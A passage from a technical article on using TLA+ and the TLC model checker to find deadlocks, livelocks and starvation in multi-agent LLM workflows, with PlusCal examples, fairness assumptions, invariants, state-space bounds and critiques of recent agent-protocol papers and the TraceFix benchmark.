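| 8 | Done | Done | Done | none | 8 |
| 9 | askFigures | Done | review | none | 10 |
| 10 | getFigures | Done | review | "request" | none |

The analyst has only one label, so a single step takes it from `serve` to `Done`. In state 5 the reviewer either accepts the draft, which leads to state 6, or asks for a revision, which leads to state 7. State 8 is the normal end, and `Terminating` gives it a step back to itself. State 10 has no next state.

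TLC's counterexample visits eight states: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The last one looks roughly like this in its output:

```
/\ requests = <<"request">>
/\ figures  = <<>>
/\ drafts   = <<>>
/\ verdicts = <<>>
/\ pc = [writer |-> "getFigures", analyst |-> "Done", reviewer |-> "review"]
```

A deadlock trace is easiest to read from the end. In the final state, for example, the reviewer may be waiting for a draft from the writer, who is waiting for figures from the analyst, who has finished. If every stuck agent is waiting for exactly one other agent, following the waits leads either to a finished agent or into a cycle. A finished agent suggests that it stopped too early, and a cycle suggests that the agents acquire locks or wait for messages in the wrong order.

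This deadlock does not depend on timing. In each state of the table at most one agent can act, and the only branch is the reviewer's decision. An ordinary test would therefore find the fault the first time the reviewer asked for a revision. TLC finds it sooner only because it always tries that branch. The deadlock between the coder and the tester, however, depends on which of them acts first.

A tempting repair is to let the analyst serve two requests before it stops. But if the reviewer accepts the first draft, the analyst is left waiting for a second request that never comes, and TLC reports a deadlock after six steps. If the reviewer asks for two revisions, the writer's third request goes unanswered. No fixed number works, because the reviewer may ask for any number of revisions, or for none. The analyst has to go on until someone tells it that the work is finished, and the writer is the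 first to know:

```
\* in the writer
getVerdict:
    either
        receive(verdicts, "accept");
        send(requests, "finished");
    or
        receive(verdicts, "revise");
        goto askFigures;
    end either;

\* in the analyst
serve:
    either
        receive(requests, "request");
        send(figures, "figures");
        goto serve;
    or
        receive(requests, "finished");
    end either;
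```

TLC reports no deadlock in the repaired workflow, which has nine states, one fewer than the faulty one. After a revision request the analyst is still at `serve`, so when the writer goes back to `askFigures` the whole system returns to state 1. The nine states therefore cover runs with any number of revisions, because a longer run only repeats the same loop.

### Where deadlocks come from

This fault occurs at full size in the seven-agent survey workflow, task 3H in the TraceFix benchmark. Its four researchers, data analyst, reviewer and editor-in-chief exchange messages over seventeen channels and share six locks, one for each of the four sections, one for the figure repository and one for the database. Xia and colleagues describe a 97-step counterexample that ends with the editor waiting for the reviewer, the reviewer for researcher D, and researcher D for the analyst, which has already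 stopped.

Part of that length comes from the definition of deadlock. TLC can't report a deadlock until no agent can act, so the trace must also show the other three researchers finishing their work, although they have nothing to do with the fault. The reader has to pick out the few steps that matter.

The LLM that repaired the protocol needed two attempts. The first repair let the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order, and replaced the fixed number of requests with a flag for each researcher showing whether that researcher had finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, because it counted approvals and left when it had enough. The second repair gave the reviewer the same kind of flags and an explicit message, `review_done`, to set them. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding an error.

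The same counting mistake, a natural one in such a loop, occurs in task 6H, where several developers build features in parallel. The reviewer stops after three approvals, one for each developer, but a developer whose approved change later fails in the build or in staging needs another review. If the reviewer approves developer A's work twice and developer B's once, it stops before approving anything from developer C. The repair again replaces the count with a flag for each developer.

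Task 6H also contains the circular wait of the coder and the tester. In outline, the code before and after the repair was:

```
\* before
developer:   acquire(repo);    ...  acquire(server);
runner:      acquire(server);  ...  acquire(repo);

\* after
developer:   acquire(repo);    ...  release(repo);
runner:      acquire(server);  ...  release(server);
```

The runner is the agent that builds and tests the code. TLC found the state in which each of the two holds its first lock and waits for the other's. The coder and the tester were repaired by making both take the repository first. That works because an agent can then wait only for a lock later in the agreed order, and such waits can't form a cycle. The repair of 6H goes further because neither of these two agents now waits for the other's lock.

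This second kind of repair is easier to reason about, but it isn't always available, because it changes who does what. In 6H it removed the build-server step from the developers' merging instructions. TLC can confirm that the new arrangement is free of deadlock, but not whether the developers needed that step, so someone who knows the task has to review the change.

The deadlock trace looks different when an agent commits to a branch before the message for that branch is available. The writer does this when the branches of its `either` have separate labels. The survey workflow then deadlocks after six steps, even with the repaired analyst. In the last state, the writer is at `waitAccept` and cannot receive the unread "revise" message.

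Adding an agent can also create a deadlock. *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+* (Merz, 2025) models a producer that puts items into a buffer with room for only one, and consumers that take them out. The producer goes to sleep if it finds the buffer full, and a consumer goes to sleep if it finds the buffer empty. Every successful put or take wakes one sleeping agent, which can be the producer or a consumer. This works with one consumer, but TLC reports a deadlock when there are two.

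A deadlock can occur when one producer and two consumers share a buffer that holds one item. Both consumers find the buffer empty and go to sleep. The producer adds an item, wakes the first consumer, then finds the buffer full and goes to sleep. The first consumer takes the item but wakes the second consumer instead of the producer. Both consumers then find the buffer empty and go back to sleep, leaving no process awake to wake the producer. A planning agent that hands out tasks to several coding agents through a short queue could fail in the same way if a wake-up message can go to any sleeping agent. Waking all the sleepers each time prevents this deadlock.

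### An agent that never stops

Many agent systems include a process that reports at regular intervals that the system is running. In PlusCal it needs only a few lines:

```
fair process heartbeat = "heartbeat"
variable light = FALSE;
begin
beat:
    while TRUE do
        light := ~light;
    end while;
end process;
```

`~` means "not", so the light goes on and off forever. With this process added to the original survey workflow, in which the analyst stops too early, TLC finds twenty states, two for each row of the table, and reports no deadlock. The writer and the reviewer are still stuck, but the heartbeat can always take another step, so `ENABLED Next` is true in every state.

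This is a *partial deadlock*, in which some agents can never act again but at least one other still can. In *Reproducing deadlock in TLA+*, Neverov (2019) expected a deadlock report in a similar case, where a thread waits for a lock but the other thread it depends on never comes. Lamport answered that at least one action was possible in every state of that specification. Neverov concluded that "deadlock" had been the wrong word and that he had wanted to see a liveness property violated.

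Xia and colleagues leave liveness unchecked, partly because they argue that deadlock freedom already covers the most dangerous coordination failures, states in which no agent can act. That argument is reasonable for protocols in which every agent stops or waits when it has nothing to do. It is much weaker for workflows with a heartbeat, a monitor or an agent that keeps checking its inbox, because the work can stop completely while some agent can still act, and the deadlock check can still pass.

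An inbox check can hide a deadlock even without an extra process. Suppose the writer, instead of waiting for the figures, looks for them and looks again if they haven't come:

```
getFigures:
    either
        receive(figures, "figures");
    or
        goto getFigures;    \* nothing yet, look again
    end either;
```

The second branch changes no variable, but it is still a step that `Next` allows. Lamport, replying to Yang (2018) in *Question about some concepts*, distinguishes two definitions of deadlock that differ on this point. Under the general definition, a system is deadlocked if the only steps left to it change nothing. TLC looks for a state in which no step satisfies `Next`, so it reports no deadlock in a state where `Next` allows a step that changes nothing. With the polling writer, the survey workflow has the same ten states as before, but state 10 now leads back to itself,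 as state 8 does.

If TLC reported every agent that is unable to act, it would also flag normal waiting. In both state 2 and state 10, the writer is waiting for figures, the reviewer is waiting for a draft, and one request is in the queue. The states differ only in the analyst, which is about to answer in state 2 and has stopped in state 10.

### Invariants that catch part of it

Some of these failures leave traces that an invariant can detect. The simplest invariants concern the end of a run. They can't be statements in an agent's own code because, as Lamport, in *Session 7 Processes*, points out for two processes, there is no place in either where a statement would run only after both had done their work. The condition has to refer to `pc` instead. For the locks of the coder and the tester it looks like this:

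```
BothDone == pc["coder"] = "Done" /\ pc["tester"] = "Done"

NoOrphanLocks == BothDone =>
    \A r \in {"repo", "server"} : holder[r] = "nobody"
```

If the tester finishes last without releasing the server, no other agent is waiting for it, so there is no deadlock to report, but the invariant still fails. The fault would matter in practice if the lock persisted after the run, because the server would still be locked when the next team of agents needed it.

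`Drained`, the corresponding invariant for channels, catches a worse mistake in the survey workflow. In the earlier case of the duplicated draft, the reviewer first sends the draft back and then accepts it. With the repaired analyst, the writer reads "revise", obtains new figures and sends a new draft. It then reads "accept", tells the analyst the work is finished, and stops. All three agents have reached `Done`, so TLC treats this as normal termination. But the new draft is still in the queue, and the writer treats it as accepted although nobody has reviewed it.

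Neither invariant helps with the heartbeat example. Both have the form "if all the agents have finished, then ...", and Lamport, in *Session 6 Labels and the Translation*, notes that such a formula is trivially true in every other state. In a partial deadlock the stuck agents never finish, so the condition never applies. A stricter version looks at each agent separately:

```
NoDeadLetters ==
    /\ (pc["analyst"]  = "Done") => (requests = <<>>)
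    /\ (pc["reviewer"] = "Done") => (drafts = <<>>)
    /\ (pc["writer"]   = "Done") => (figures = <<>> /\ verdicts = <<>>)
```

A message to an agent that has finished will never be read, whatever the other agents do. State 10 violates the stricter invariant with or without a heartbeat. In a large workflow, it should also give a shorter trace. In task 3H, it would fail as soon as researcher D sent the second request to the stopped analyst, even if other agents were still running. A similar invariant can require that no finished agent still holds a lock.

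A circular wait passes even these stricter tests, because both agents in it are unfinished. To detect it when a heartbeat is running, the specification has to apply the deadlock test to the working agents alone. The translator makes this easy, since it defines a separate formula for the steps of each process:

```
Workers == writer \/ analyst \/ reviewer

NoStuckWorkers == AllDone \/ ENABLED <<Workers>>_vars
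```

The brackets with `_vars` restrict the test to steps that change at least one variable. The invariant therefore fails in state 10 whether a heartbeat or the writer's polling hid the deadlock from TLC's deadlock check. The same invariant, written for the coder and the tester instead of the three workers, detects their circular wait.

The author has to choose the group carefully. If the workers sometimes wait for a person's approval, or for a timer outside the group, the invariant fails in states where nothing is wrong. It also fails only if the whole group is stuck, so the test passes when two of five agents block each other while the other three keep working. The author could write a separate invariant for every pair and every larger group, but most of these would raise false alarms, since it is normal for two agents to both be waiting for a third.

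The test can also miss polling that takes more than one step. A writer that checks its inbox, pauses and checks again moves between two labels, so `pc` changes each time and the writer always has a real step to take. Each state in this loop is acceptable on its own, because a writer that has found its inbox empty may be one step away from receiving its figures. The fault is that the figures never arrive. To rule that out, the specification has to require that every request for figures eventually gets an answer, which is a liveness property.

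## Liveness, starvation and the fairness assumptions they need

In TLA+, the requirement that every request for figures eventually gets an answer takes one line:

```
Answered == (requests = <<"request">>) ~> (figures = <<"figures">>)
```

The sign `~>` means "leads to". `P ~> Q` is short for `[](P => <>Q)`, where `<>` means "eventually". Whenever a request is in the queue, the figures must therefore arrive then or later. Two more liveness properties matter for many agent workflows:

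```
Termination == <>AllDone

NoStarvation == \A a \in {"coder", "tester"} :
    (pc[a] = "take") ~> (pc[a] = "use")
```

`Termination` requires every run to reach a state in which all agents have finished. *Starvation* means that one agent waits forever for something that others keep obtaining. `NoStarvation` applies to agents that share a lock, and requires an agent at the label `take`, where it asks for the lock, to eventually reach `use`, where it holds the lock.

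The order of `[]` and `<>` matters. Wayne (2026) explains in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that `[]<>P` requires `P` to always become true again at some later point, while `<>[]P` requires `P` to eventually become true and stay true. If `P` is "the tester holds the lock", the first formula means that the tester gets its turn again and again, and the second means that it eventually keeps the lock forever, which starves the coder.

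The user lists such properties under `PROPERTY` in TLC's configuration file. Konnov and colleagues add that the file must then name the full specification, with the line `SPECIFICATION Spec`, instead of naming `Init` and `Next` separately. Otherwise TLC checks the properties without the fairness assumptions, and all three fail.

### Why agents may stand still

`[][Next]_vars` allows steps that change nothing at any point in a run, including an endless series of them. The survey workflow can therefore stay in its initial state forever and never reach `AllDone`. It can also stop just after the writer has sent its request, or when the tester is at `take` and the lock is free. In each case TLC prints the states up to that point, followed by the word "Stuttering".

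The rule keeps a formula about the writer true when someone adds a heartbeat light to the system, because the writer's variables stay the same while the light blinks. But the heartbeat also makes a second kind of useless run possible, in which the light blinks forever and the analyst never reads the request in its queue. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which has LLM agents prove temporal properties, describes both kinds: runs in which nothing happens, and runs in which only irrelevant events repeat in a loop.

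A *fairness* assumption excludes such runs. TLA+ has two built-in forms:

```
WF_vars(A) == [](  []ENABLED <<A>>_vars  =>  <><<A>>_vars )
SF_vars(A) == []( []<>ENABLED <<A>>_vars =>  <><<A>>_vars )
```

*Weak fairness* (`WF`) means that if an `A` step that changes a variable stays possible without interruption, it eventually happens. *Strong fairness* (`SF`) means that such a step eventually happens if it keeps becoming possible, even with interruptions. Every run that satisfies strong fairness also satisfies weak fairness.

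PlusCal produces these formulas from a few keywords:

| In PlusCal | Assumption |
|---|---|
| `process` | None: the agent may stop anywhere |
| `fair process` | Weak fairness for the agent's steps taken together |
| `fair+ process` | Strong fairness for the agent's steps taken together |
| `take:+` in a fair process | Strong fairness for the step at `take` as well |
| `take:-` in a fair process | No fairness for the step at `take` |

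The last form suits an agent that is free never to ask for anything again.

All three agents in the survey workflow are fair processes, so the translator adds `WF_vars(writer)`, `WF_vars(analyst)` and `WF_vars(reviewer)` to the specification. With the repaired analyst, `Answered` now holds, because once a request is in the queue, the analyst can read it and no other agent can disable that step.

With the original analyst, `Answered` fails, and a heartbeat no longer hides the fault. TLC prints the path to the state where the second request waits for an analyst that has finished, followed by a loop in which only the light changes. Weak fairness does not exclude this loop because none of the three agents can take a step.

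For an LLM agent, weak fairness includes the assumption that every model call returns. In *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers*, van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck (2026) warn that even weak fairness is a rather strong assumption and may exclude runs that really occur. A run in which a model call hangs forever is one example. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) turns the assumption into a requirement that every operation an agent delegates must return a result or fail, for example through a timeout. It calls this requirement "fairness" too. If the orchestration code enforces a timeout, the specification needs a branch for it, and weak fairness then assumes only that the timer works.

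### A reviewer that never accepts

In the repaired survey workflow, `Termination` still fails. Without the values of the variables, TLC's counterexample looks roughly like this:

```
State 1: <Initial predicate>
State 2: <askFigures>
State 3: <serve>
State 4: <getFigures>
State 5: <sendDraft>
State 6: <review>
Back to state 1: <getVerdict>
```

Each line names the step that led to the state. In the sixth state the reviewer has asked for a revision, and when the writer reads that verdict, the workflow returns to its initial state. Every liveness counterexample from TLC is a path into a cycle. Here the path is empty because the cycle contains the initial state. When TLC prints "Stuttering", the cycle is a single state.

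This is a *livelock*, in which the agents keep taking steps forever without finishing the work. In each round the writer takes four steps and the analyst and the reviewer take one each. Because every agent takes a step in every round, the run satisfies weak fairness for every process, and changing `fair` to `fair+` makes no difference. There are three reasonable ways to deal with the livelock, which differ mainly in what they assume about the LLM that reviews the drafts.

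**Cap the revisions.** The reviewer gets a counter, `rounds`, which starts at 0:

```
review:
    receive(drafts, "draft");
    either
        send(verdicts, "accept");
    or
        await rounds < 3;
        rounds := rounds + 1;
        send(verdicts, "revise");
        goto review;
    end either;
```

The workflow now has 35 reachable states, and the only cycle left is the finished state repeating itself. The longest run takes 25 steps. With no other cycles, a run that keeps moving must eventually end, and if TLC finds no deadlock, it can only end with all agents finished. A cap therefore lets the ordinary deadlock check show that every run finishes, as long as it keeps moving.

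The cap requires no assumption about the LLM's judgement, provided that the orchestration code does the counting. But the workflow can then finish without the reviewer's approval, because the fourth draft goes through regardless unless the code hands it to a person. *VERDICT* (2026), a system whose agents verify the functions of a program in parallel, distinguishes termination from convergence. Every agent has a budget of cycles and every round has a time limit, so the orchestrator always terminates. An agent *converges* only if it stops with all its obligations met and no event waiting for it, and an agent that stops because it has used up its budget has not converged.

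A workflow with caps and timeouts can still get stuck. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol by which agents jointly maintain a knowledge base. The protocol limits how often agents may dispute or resubmit an entry and puts a timeout on every unfinished state, and Johnson concludes that each entry eventually becomes active, superseded or retracted. The argument assumes that every timeout leads to retraction, but under the protocol's rules, a disputed entry that times out is frozen until an administrator reviews it. If no administrator does, the entry stays disputed, which is not a final state, and the property fails. Johnson presents the argument as an informal sketch and leaves checking with TLA+ for later. TLC should find this failure quickly if the model includes the freeze.

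**Assume that the reviewer eventually accepts.** The assumption has to single out acceptance:

```
Accept == review /\ pc'["reviewer"] = "Done"

FairSpec == Spec /\ SF_vars(Accept)
```

PlusCal has no keyword for assuming fairness of acceptance alone. Both verdicts belong to the label `review`, so a reviewer that always asks for a revision would satisfy `review:+`. Giving acceptance its own label inside the `either` doesn't help, because the step at that label becomes possible only after the reviewer has chosen to accept. Weak fairness of `Accept` isn't enough, because the reviewer can accept only while a draft is waiting, which is the case in one of the cycle's six states. Strong fairness of `Accept` rules out repeating the cycle forever, and `Termination` holds.

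Van Glabbeek and colleagues describe fairness as the assumption that whatever is tried often enough eventually succeeds. Applied to a reviewer accepting drafts, this is a claim about the LLM, and it may be false. If every draft has at least a 5% chance of acceptance, regardless of what came before, endless rejection has probability zero. The assumption is then justified, although the writer may need up to 20 drafts on average. If the chance starts at one half and halves with each round, perhaps because the reviewer's old objections stay in its context, the reviewer never accepts in about 29% of runs. And if the prompt contains two requirements that no draft can meet at once, a reviewer that follows it will reject every draft.

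The check is useful even if the fairness assumption is unrealistic. Any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies strong fairness of `Accept`, so if TLC confirms `Termination` under `FairSpec`, the workflow can finish from every reachable state. That guarantee holds for any reviewer and would be enough for many teams. Wayne points out that TLA+ cannot express it directly, because a TLA+ property must hold for each behaviour separately and cannot require that a suitable behaviour exists.

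**Prove only what follows from acceptance.** The third option leaves the reviewer free and checks what the other agents do:

```
Finishes == (pc["reviewer"] = "Done") ~> AllDone
```

In words, if the reviewer eventually accepts, the work finishes. The repaired workflow satisfies this with weak fairness alone, and endless revision does not violate it. Unfortunately the original workflow satisfies it as well. There, a request for revision ends in the deadlock, so the reviewer never accepts and `Finishes` requires nothing. With a heartbeat running, the deadlock check passes too. The property needs a companion:

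```
Revised == (verdicts = <<"revise">>) ~> (drafts = <<"draft">>)
```

`Revised` fails in the original workflow and holds in the repaired one. Together, the two formulas require the other agents to do their work whatever the reviewer decides. For a workflow that allows unlimited revisions, this pair is the best choice, because the only assumption it needs about the LLM is that its calls return.

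Anyone who writes an assumption into a property by hand should make sure that some run can satisfy it. Suppose the author expresses the reviewer's good will like this:

```
[]<>(verdicts = <<"accept">>) => Termination
```

The left side requires the reviewer to accept again and again, but the reviewer stops after accepting once. No run meets this condition, so the formula is true of every version of the workflow, including the broken one. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that generates supervisors for robots. The supervisor has to reach its goal only if the environment satisfies an assumption about retries. With one way of writing that assumption, a supervisor that gives up after a single failure prevents the environment from satisfying it, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

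### Two agents and one lock

Starvation needs only two agents that use the same test server over and over:

```
variable holder = "nobody";

fair process agent \in {"coder", "tester"}
begin
take:
    await holder = "nobody";
    holder := self;
use:
    holder := "nobody";
    goto take;
end process;
```

`self` is the name of the process that takes the step. The workflow has three states: the server is free, the coder has it, or the tester has it. The workflow can't deadlock, but TLC reports that `NoStarvation` fails, with a two-state cycle in which the coder repeatedly takes and releases the server.

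In this cycle, the tester's step is enabled whenever the server is free and disabled each time the coder takes the server first. Because the step never stays enabled, weak fairness permits the tester to wait forever. Strong fairness requires the tester to take the step eventually, since it keeps becoming enabled again. Replacing `fair process` with `fair+ process` therefore makes the property hold.

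Specifications of real systems use strong fairness in the same way. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of proof tasks for TLA+, includes a specification of processors that compete for locks. The specification assumes weak fairness for the processors' ordinary steps and strong fairness for the steps that acquire a lock.

Whether the assumption is true depends on the lock. If the lock service keeps a queue, the specification can describe the queue and needs no strong fairness:

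```
ask:
    queue := Append(queue, self);
take:
    await Head(queue) = self;    \* first in the queue: lock granted
use:
    queue := Tail(queue);
    goto ask;
```

An agent at the front of the queue stays there until it has used the server, so its step at `take` remains possible and weak fairness is enough. The queue also limits the wait, whereas strong fairness alone would let the coder go first a million times. Van Glabbeek and colleagues call a guarantee with such a limit *bounded bypass*.

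Many agents poll for a lock instead of queuing for it. If they find it taken, they pause and try again. If the coder releases and retakes the server during each of the tester's pauses, the server is busy every time the tester checks. Strong fairness doesn't exclude this run, even if it applies only to successful attempts, because the tester is never ready to try while the server is free. This can realistically happen when one agent checks every thirty seconds and another frees the server for a few milliseconds at a time. A specification that replaces the polling with a plain `await` and strong fairness would pass model checking even though the real tester can starve.

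Van Glabbeek and colleagues avoid both kinds of fairness assumption when checking more than a dozen locking algorithms. They use a weaker assumption called *justness*, under which a possible step eventually happens unless a step that interferes with it happens first. An agent can no longer stall because of unrelated activity such as the heartbeat. But the coder does interfere with the tester by taking the server, so the tester may still starve. TLA+ has no built-in operator for justness, but the idea is useful for checking whether an agent in a specification waits because others are in its way or only because the model lets it stand still.

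With or without a queue, an agent that never releases the server blocks all the others. A timeout on the lock makes it reasonable to assume weak fairness for the release step. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that keep local copies of shared documents, in which the right to write expires after 30 seconds by default. If the agent has not committed its change by then, the protocol restores the last committed version and frees the document. Parakhin found that on slow cloud machines, where model calls took more than 20 seconds, this also undid valid changes because the timer ran out before the LLM had finished writing. An agent that is always too slow could keep losing its work and starting again, in which case the timeout would have replaced waiting with a livelock.

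Retrying API calls relies on a similar assumption, that a repeated call eventually succeeds. If a provider is briefly overloaded, it's reasonable to assume strong fairness of the successful reply. It's wrong to assume it for a revoked key or a prompt that exceeds the model's context limit, because every attempt fails for the same reason. *Realizability Is Not Enough* shows that the wording of the assumption matters here too. If the supervisor does something else between two attempts, such as logging the failure, one natural formulation lets the environment fail every attempt without violating the assumption. It's usually better to specify the failure as a separate branch and include the number of attempts after which the code gives up.

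### Whether to check liveness at all

Xia and colleagues deliberately left liveness out of TraceFix. They argue that agent protocols routinely contain open-ended loops that are valid business logic. For example, a reviewer may reject indefinitely, so a check that required termination would flag correct protocols as faulty.

This is a valid argument against `Termination` with weak fairness, since the repaired survey workflow fails that check even though nothing is wrong with it. It also counts against a cap if the business really wants unlimited revisions. It doesn't count against the other two remedies, because strong fairness of `Accept` leaves the workflow unchanged, and the combination of `Finishes` and `Revised` explicitly allows endless rejection. Xia and colleagues drop all liveness properties, but their argument shows only that one is unsuitable.

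Some properties need no judgement about the business at all. A program could derive them from the topology, in the way that TraceFix already derives its safety checks:

```
\* for every channel: messages do not wait for ever
(requests /= <<>>) ~> (requests = <<>>)

\* for every lock and agent: whoever takes it lets go of it
(holder["repo"] = "coder") ~> (holder["repo"] /= "coder")
```

Endless revision satisfies the first formula because every round empties the queues. The original analyst violates it with or without a heartbeat. The second formula detects the circular wait between the coder and the tester even while other agents keep running, which the deadlock check and most invariants cannot do. TraceFix writes every agent as a `fair process`, so its specifications already include the necessary weak fairness. Both formulas can raise false alarms, the first for a busy queue that never empties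 and the second for an agent that holds one lock while it competes for another. In the second case, the specification writer has to add strong fairness or model the lock's queue.

Liveness checks also take more time and memory than safety checks, the bounds that keep a search finite can distort their results, and LLMs have trouble writing liveness properties. It is unclear how much the checks would help, because Xia and colleagues count deadlocks and livelocks together in their runtime experiments and the number of livelocks can't be recovered from their figures.

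Most agent specifications from 2026 cover only safety properties. *AgentRFC* (2026) checks eleven invariants of agent protocols, but its specification has no fairness assumption and so could not support a liveness check. Khan explicitly lists liveness as a gap in the proofs about locking.

Token Coherence, published in March 2026, follows the same pattern. Parakhin reports that TLC searched about 2,400 states with three agents and one document and found no deadlock and no violation of three safety properties: two agents never hold modified copies at once, version numbers never decrease, and no agent works with an outdated copy for more than three steps. The formulas printed in the paper can't be the whole model, though, because they allow an agent to read five times in a row, which breaks the three-step limit.

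Parakhin plans to add a liveness property in the next version: an agent with an outdated copy eventually gets a current one. Parakhin expects this to hold under weak fairness of the fetch step, and the printed rules support this, because no other agent's step can make the fetch impossible. However, an agent may never get to write. It needs a current copy before it can ask for the right to write, and another agent that already has that right can make the copy outdated again with every change. The first agent then fetches forever. Weak fairness permits this for the same reason it permits the tester to starve, so a liveness check limited to fetching would miss it.

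*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) writes its liveness property as a formula. Its agents must agree on compatible actions, and the property is that every agent eventually commits or fails. The paper warns that "a liveness property asserted without a synchrony assumption is false", meaning that messages must arrive within some time limit for the agents to make progress. Checking the formula with TLC is left to future work. The formula is also easy to satisfy, since it holds even in a run where every agent fails.

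Two specifications were checked for liveness. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) assumes weak fairness of the clock and of the step that evaluates a request. Mallick and Chebolu (2026) checked that *µACP*, a message protocol for agents on small devices, eventually delivers messages to working agents. They ran TLC with three to seven agents and channels that could lose or duplicate messages, and found no counterexample in up to about ten million states.

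That result depends on three assumptions. After some unknown moment, every message on a stable channel arrives within a fixed time. A channel that carries infinitely many messages delivers infinitely many of them, which is a form of strong fairness. Fewer than half of the agents fail, and they fail only by crashing or falling silent. Mallick and Chebolu also used symmetry reduction, which saves work by treating states as equal if they differ only in how identical agents are labelled. TLC warns against using this option in liveness checks because it can make TLC miss violations.

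Small devices that resend a message until they get a confirmation may well meet these conditions, but teams of LLM agents fit them less well. The guarantee about lossy channels helps only a sender that never stops resending, and an agent's code typically gives up after a few attempts. An LLM agent can also fail by sending a confident wrong answer, which the third assumption excludes.

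## Bounds, state counts and what "no error found" covers

When TLC finishes without finding an error, it prints "No error has been found" and some counts. For one model in *Agent Control Protocol*, TLC generated about 5.7 million states, of which 3.1 million were distinct, and left none in its queue. The empty queue matters most because it means TLC had nothing left to explore, so the result covers every run that the specification and its bounds allow.

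The repaired nine-state survey workflow reaches that zero without any limit. But if the author adds a variable `rounds` that counts the revisions, every round produces new states and the search never ends. A queue that one agent fills faster than another empties it has the same effect, as does an orchestrator that can always start one more agent. If no agent's behaviour depends on the counter, the best remedy is to delete it. Otherwise the search needs a *bound*, a limit on agents, queue length, retries or counters that keeps it finite.

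### How states multiply

Each additional agent multiplies the number of states. In the TraceFix benchmark, the dining philosophers problem has 336 states with three philosophers, about 17,000 with five and about 867,000 with seven, so each added philosopher multiplies the count by about seven. Xia and colleagues describe the growth as on the order of 2^n, which would mean a fourfold increase for every two philosophers added, but their counts rise about fiftyfold. At this rate, ten philosophers would have around 300 million states and twelve around 15 billion.

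Faster hardware makes room for only a few more agents. Perera (2026), in *TLA+ Model Checking 4,600× Faster on a GPU*, cut the search of a database commit protocol from 4 hours 40 minutes in TLC to 3.65 seconds on a graphics card. His checker found the same number of states as TLC on every model that both finished. When each added philosopher multiplies the number of states by seven, a 4,600-fold speed-up allows four more philosophers, if there is enough memory.

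A lock's value adds few states, because the agents' positions usually determine who holds it. Taking the lock is a separate step, so each agent gains an extra position, but the lock also rules out combinations in which two agents hold it at once. For the coder and the tester, the locks exclude three of the sixteen combinations.

Queues could in principle increase the state count much more. A queue with room for three messages of two kinds can have 15 different contents, so seventeen such queues have about 10^20 combinations. The seven-agent survey has seventeen queues but reaches only 7.7 million states, because an agent that sends a request usually waits for the reply, which leaves most queues empty most of the time.

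The size of a topology is therefore a poor guide to the size of the search, as five of the 48 benchmark tasks show:

| Task | Agents | Locks | Channels | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16E, release pipeline | 3 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| 12H, shared kitchen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3,700 |
| 8H, full-stack development | 7 | 5 | 20 | 12,000 |
| 1H, shared codebase | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.1 million |
| 3H, survey paper | 7 | 6 | 17 | 7.7 million |

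The release pipeline is the smallest task in the benchmark, and the survey paper is the largest. Task 8H has far more channels than task 1H but far fewer states, probably because its messages force its agents to act in a particular order, while agents that share only locks can interleave freely.

Xia and colleagues report that TLC checked every task in under 60 seconds, with a median below one second. All three tasks that took more than 30 seconds have over two million states, so the paper's conclusion that the time does not track the number of states is only partly right. The conclusion does fit task 1H, which took 57 seconds, longer than 3H with its 7.7 million states. Task 2H has the same numbers of agents and locks as 1H and about as many states, but it took no more than 30 seconds, so some of the variation may have nothing to do with the specifications.

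### Limits that TLC reports and limits it applies silently

Suppose the analyst has a budget of three requests. After the third, it reacts only to "finished", so a fourth request would block the workflow. The specification also counts revisions in `rounds`, and the author decides to stop at three:

```
FewRounds == rounds < 3
```

The author can give this formula to TLC in two ways, which differ by one word in the configuration file:

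```
INVARIANT  FewRounds    \* report any state that breaks it
CONSTRAINT FewRounds    \* do not search beyond such a state
```

If the revision limit is written as an invariant, TLC reports the run in which the reviewer asks for a third revision, and the author learns that the limit cuts off something the workflow can do. TLC drops that run without a message when the limit is a *state constraint*. It then never reaches the fourth request, misses the deadlock and prints "No error has been found". The *Advanced Options Page* in the TLA+ Toolbox's help explains that, under a constraint such as `len < 3`, TLC finds only states that it can reach through other states in which `len` is less than 3.

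If the orchestration code enforces the limit, the limit belongs in the reviewer's code instead, like the earlier cap on revisions. TLC then finds the deadlock, because three revisions are enough to cause the fourth request.

The number of agents is also a bound, and a result for one team size may not hold for another. For example, the producer's buffer worked with one consumer but deadlocked with two. This matters less for many agent workflows than for databases or networks, because the design names a fixed set of agents. If a workflow will only ever have one writer, one analyst and one reviewer, checking those three covers the only possible team. The bound matters more when a planner decides at run time how many workers to start.

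TraceFix writes its default limit of three messages per queue as an invariant. Since a send in TraceFix always succeeds, a passing check proves that no queue ever holds more than three messages. The limit has then excluded no behavior, so the result holds for queues of any length. This conclusion is stronger than that of Xia and colleagues, who caution that the guarantee is incomplete outside the bounds.

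### The queue-limit test and task 11H

Xia and colleagues rechecked five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages, allowing 300 seconds per run, to find out whether faults were being missed because of the default limit. Tasks 3H, 4H, 6H and 8H passed at all three limits, and task 11H timed out each time.

The passes at queue limits of five and seven were certain, because if no queue exceeds three messages, TLC searches exactly the same states under a higher limit. The choice of tasks is also odd. Xia and colleagues describe them as the five hard tasks with the most channels, but the test includes 11H, which has 16 channels, and omits 7H, which has 24, the most of any task in the benchmark's inventory.

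Task 11H is a manufacturing workflow with seven agents, four locks and two counters. Its timeout is hard to reconcile with the claim that TLC verified every task in under 60 seconds. TLC searched the 6.1 million states of 6H in 47 seconds, so the 775,000 states that the inventory lists for 11H after three repairs should not need more than five minutes at the same default limit.

The figures most likely come from different versions of the specification. Xia and colleagues link the timeout to hard tasks that finished within the time budget only with a lower queue limit or simpler retries, but they do not say what they changed in 11H. If the queue limit was an invariant, lowering it could not have been enough, because TLC would either search the same states as before or report that the queue had exceeded the limit. If the repair simplified the retries, the 60-second claim is true of the simplified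 11H, but whether the fuller version can deadlock is unknown, because a timeout means only that TLC had found no error when it stopped.

### Why liveness suffers most

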